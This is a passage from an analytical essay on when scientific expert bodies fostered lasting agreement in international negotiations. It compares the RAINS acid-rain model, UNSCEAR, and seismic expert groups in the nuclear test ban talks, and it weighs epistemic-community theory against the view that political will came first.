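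According to IIASA, negotiators adopted this search for the cheapest set of cuts as a guiding principle of the 1994 second sulphur protocol, which gave countries different targets. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model at the centre of a major environmental negotiation. Hordijk, who led the project, attributes its success to close collaboration between the scientists and the negotiators. Both IIASA and Hordijk are praising their own work, but the protocol's country-by-country targets would have been very hard to work out without a model of this kind.

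RAINS explains the form of the 1994 protocol better than it explains why governments agreed to it. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments took their first step against acid rain in 1985 without an integrated model. Scientists had built RAINS during the Cold War, but governments used it in the 1994 protocol after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the rivalry had eased.

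### What went with lasting agreement

| | UNSCEAR | Conference of Experts | Group of Scientific Experts | Air pollution programme and RAINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own measurements | No | No | Yes, through its trials | Yes, through the joint monitoring programme |
| Government-appointed experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since institute staff built the model |
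| Link to a negotiation | Deliberately kept apart | Very close | Loose until 1994, then close | Close |
| What followed | A lasting ban on atmospheric tests, to which it contributed | Scientific agreement broke down within months | A monitoring system still in use | A protocol with a different target for each country |

Lasting agreement about the science is most clearly associated with bodies that had their own measurements. The seismologists of 1976 and the air pollution experts each had data that both sides had helped to collect. In 1959 all the disputed explosions were American and the Americans had collected the data, so the Soviets could suspect the selection as well as the interpretation. UNSCEAR had no measurements of its own, but fallout came down on every country. Many could therefore measure it for themselves, and Japanese scientists could test Japanese rice without American permission.

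A narrow question seems useful but is not enough, since the Conference of Experts had one and still failed. Government appointment of experts does not explain why the other bodies succeeded, because governments appointed the experts in three of the four cases, with very different results.

A link to a negotiation gave the air pollution model its influence, but in 1959 such a link turned every technical correction into a demand for a concession, since a higher estimate of earthquakes meant more control posts and more inspections on Soviet soil. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text and saw the new data as an attempt to reopen a settled deal. The seismologists after 1976 spent years correcting their methods while no treaty depended on the result, which probably made it easier to admit that something had not worked.

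The conference also ended after seven weeks, whereas the other three bodies returned to their questions for years. A body that expects to revise its findings can more easily accommodate unexpected results like those from Hardtack II. But four cases cannot show which feature mattered most, especially since two of them produced results only after the Cold War.

### Experts who share beliefs across borders

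Political scientists have a theory about why some groups of experts change what governments do. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, called these groups epistemic communities. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. According to *Introduction*, these communities matter most when officials face a complicated problem and do not know what to do. The experts explain causes and effects, help governments work out their interests, and suggest points on which negotiators might settle. If similar experts advise several governments, those governments may come to see the problem in the same way.

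*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories of how one might start. A network of American experts developed many of these theories. The US government adopted the network's ideas as a basis for talks with the Soviets, and these ideas grew into the agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles. In Adler's account, the experts belonged to several factions, which did not agree on everything but had enough in common to oppose the same rivals.

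Experts supplied one of the ideas discussed in the test ban talks. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists, who had met at a Pugwash conference on science and world affairs, suggested putting sealed automatic seismographs in each country. The Soviet government accepted the idea and offered three sites on its territory. American officials thought they might manage with as few as seven, and the two governments could not agree on a number.

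The main objection to the theory is that governments may listen to experts who recommend what the government already wants. Adler partly allows for this, since in his account political leaders select which ideas survive. The seismologists of 1959 are a harder problem, because they had a common discipline and the same data, yet split exactly along national lines. Haas's definition can reasonably be read to exclude them from being an epistemic community, since they shared neither a practical aim nor standards for judging the evidence. But if researchers recognise a community only after its members have agreed, the theory cannot predict when experts from rival states will agree.

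In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) observes that most research on these communities has looked at scientists and examined one case at a time. Such studies can describe how a network gained influence, but they provide little evidence of how often similar networks failed.

### Whether the will to agree came first

Sceptics think governments agree when they want to, and scientists then supply the details. The 1963 test ban treaty fits this view well. Barth writes that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 prompted both sides to make a concentrated effort at arms control. The final negotiations in Moscow took ten days. The American delegation included one seismologist, and its hosts said all the Soviet seismologists were unavailable. The treaty had no provisions for verification, because each side assumed it could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments.

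The long delay before the comprehensive ban also supports the sceptics, as does Soviet behaviour in 1958. Scoville thought the Soviets made their technical concessions because they wanted an agreed report. They later used the uncertainties in the data to defend that report.

But the sceptics' view does not explain why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, apparently favoured a ban that included them. Richards and Zavales conclude that the general belief that seismic monitoring was inadequate did much to prevent such a ban. Its opponents would have looked for other arguments, and Congress might have rejected the treaty anyway. Even so, the mistaken estimates of 1959 gave opponents a strong argument at a time when the leaders were willing to negotiate. The will to agree may be necessary, but a poor assessment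 can still help prevent an agreement.

A good scientific assessment cannot sustain political will. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed but did not ratify it. *What Russia's CTBT De-Ratification Means for Global Nuclear Risks* (Chun, Einhorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Russian parliament took up a bill in October 2023 to withdraw Russia's ratification. The bill became law the following month. Moscow said it was matching the American position and did not blame any fault in the monitoring system.
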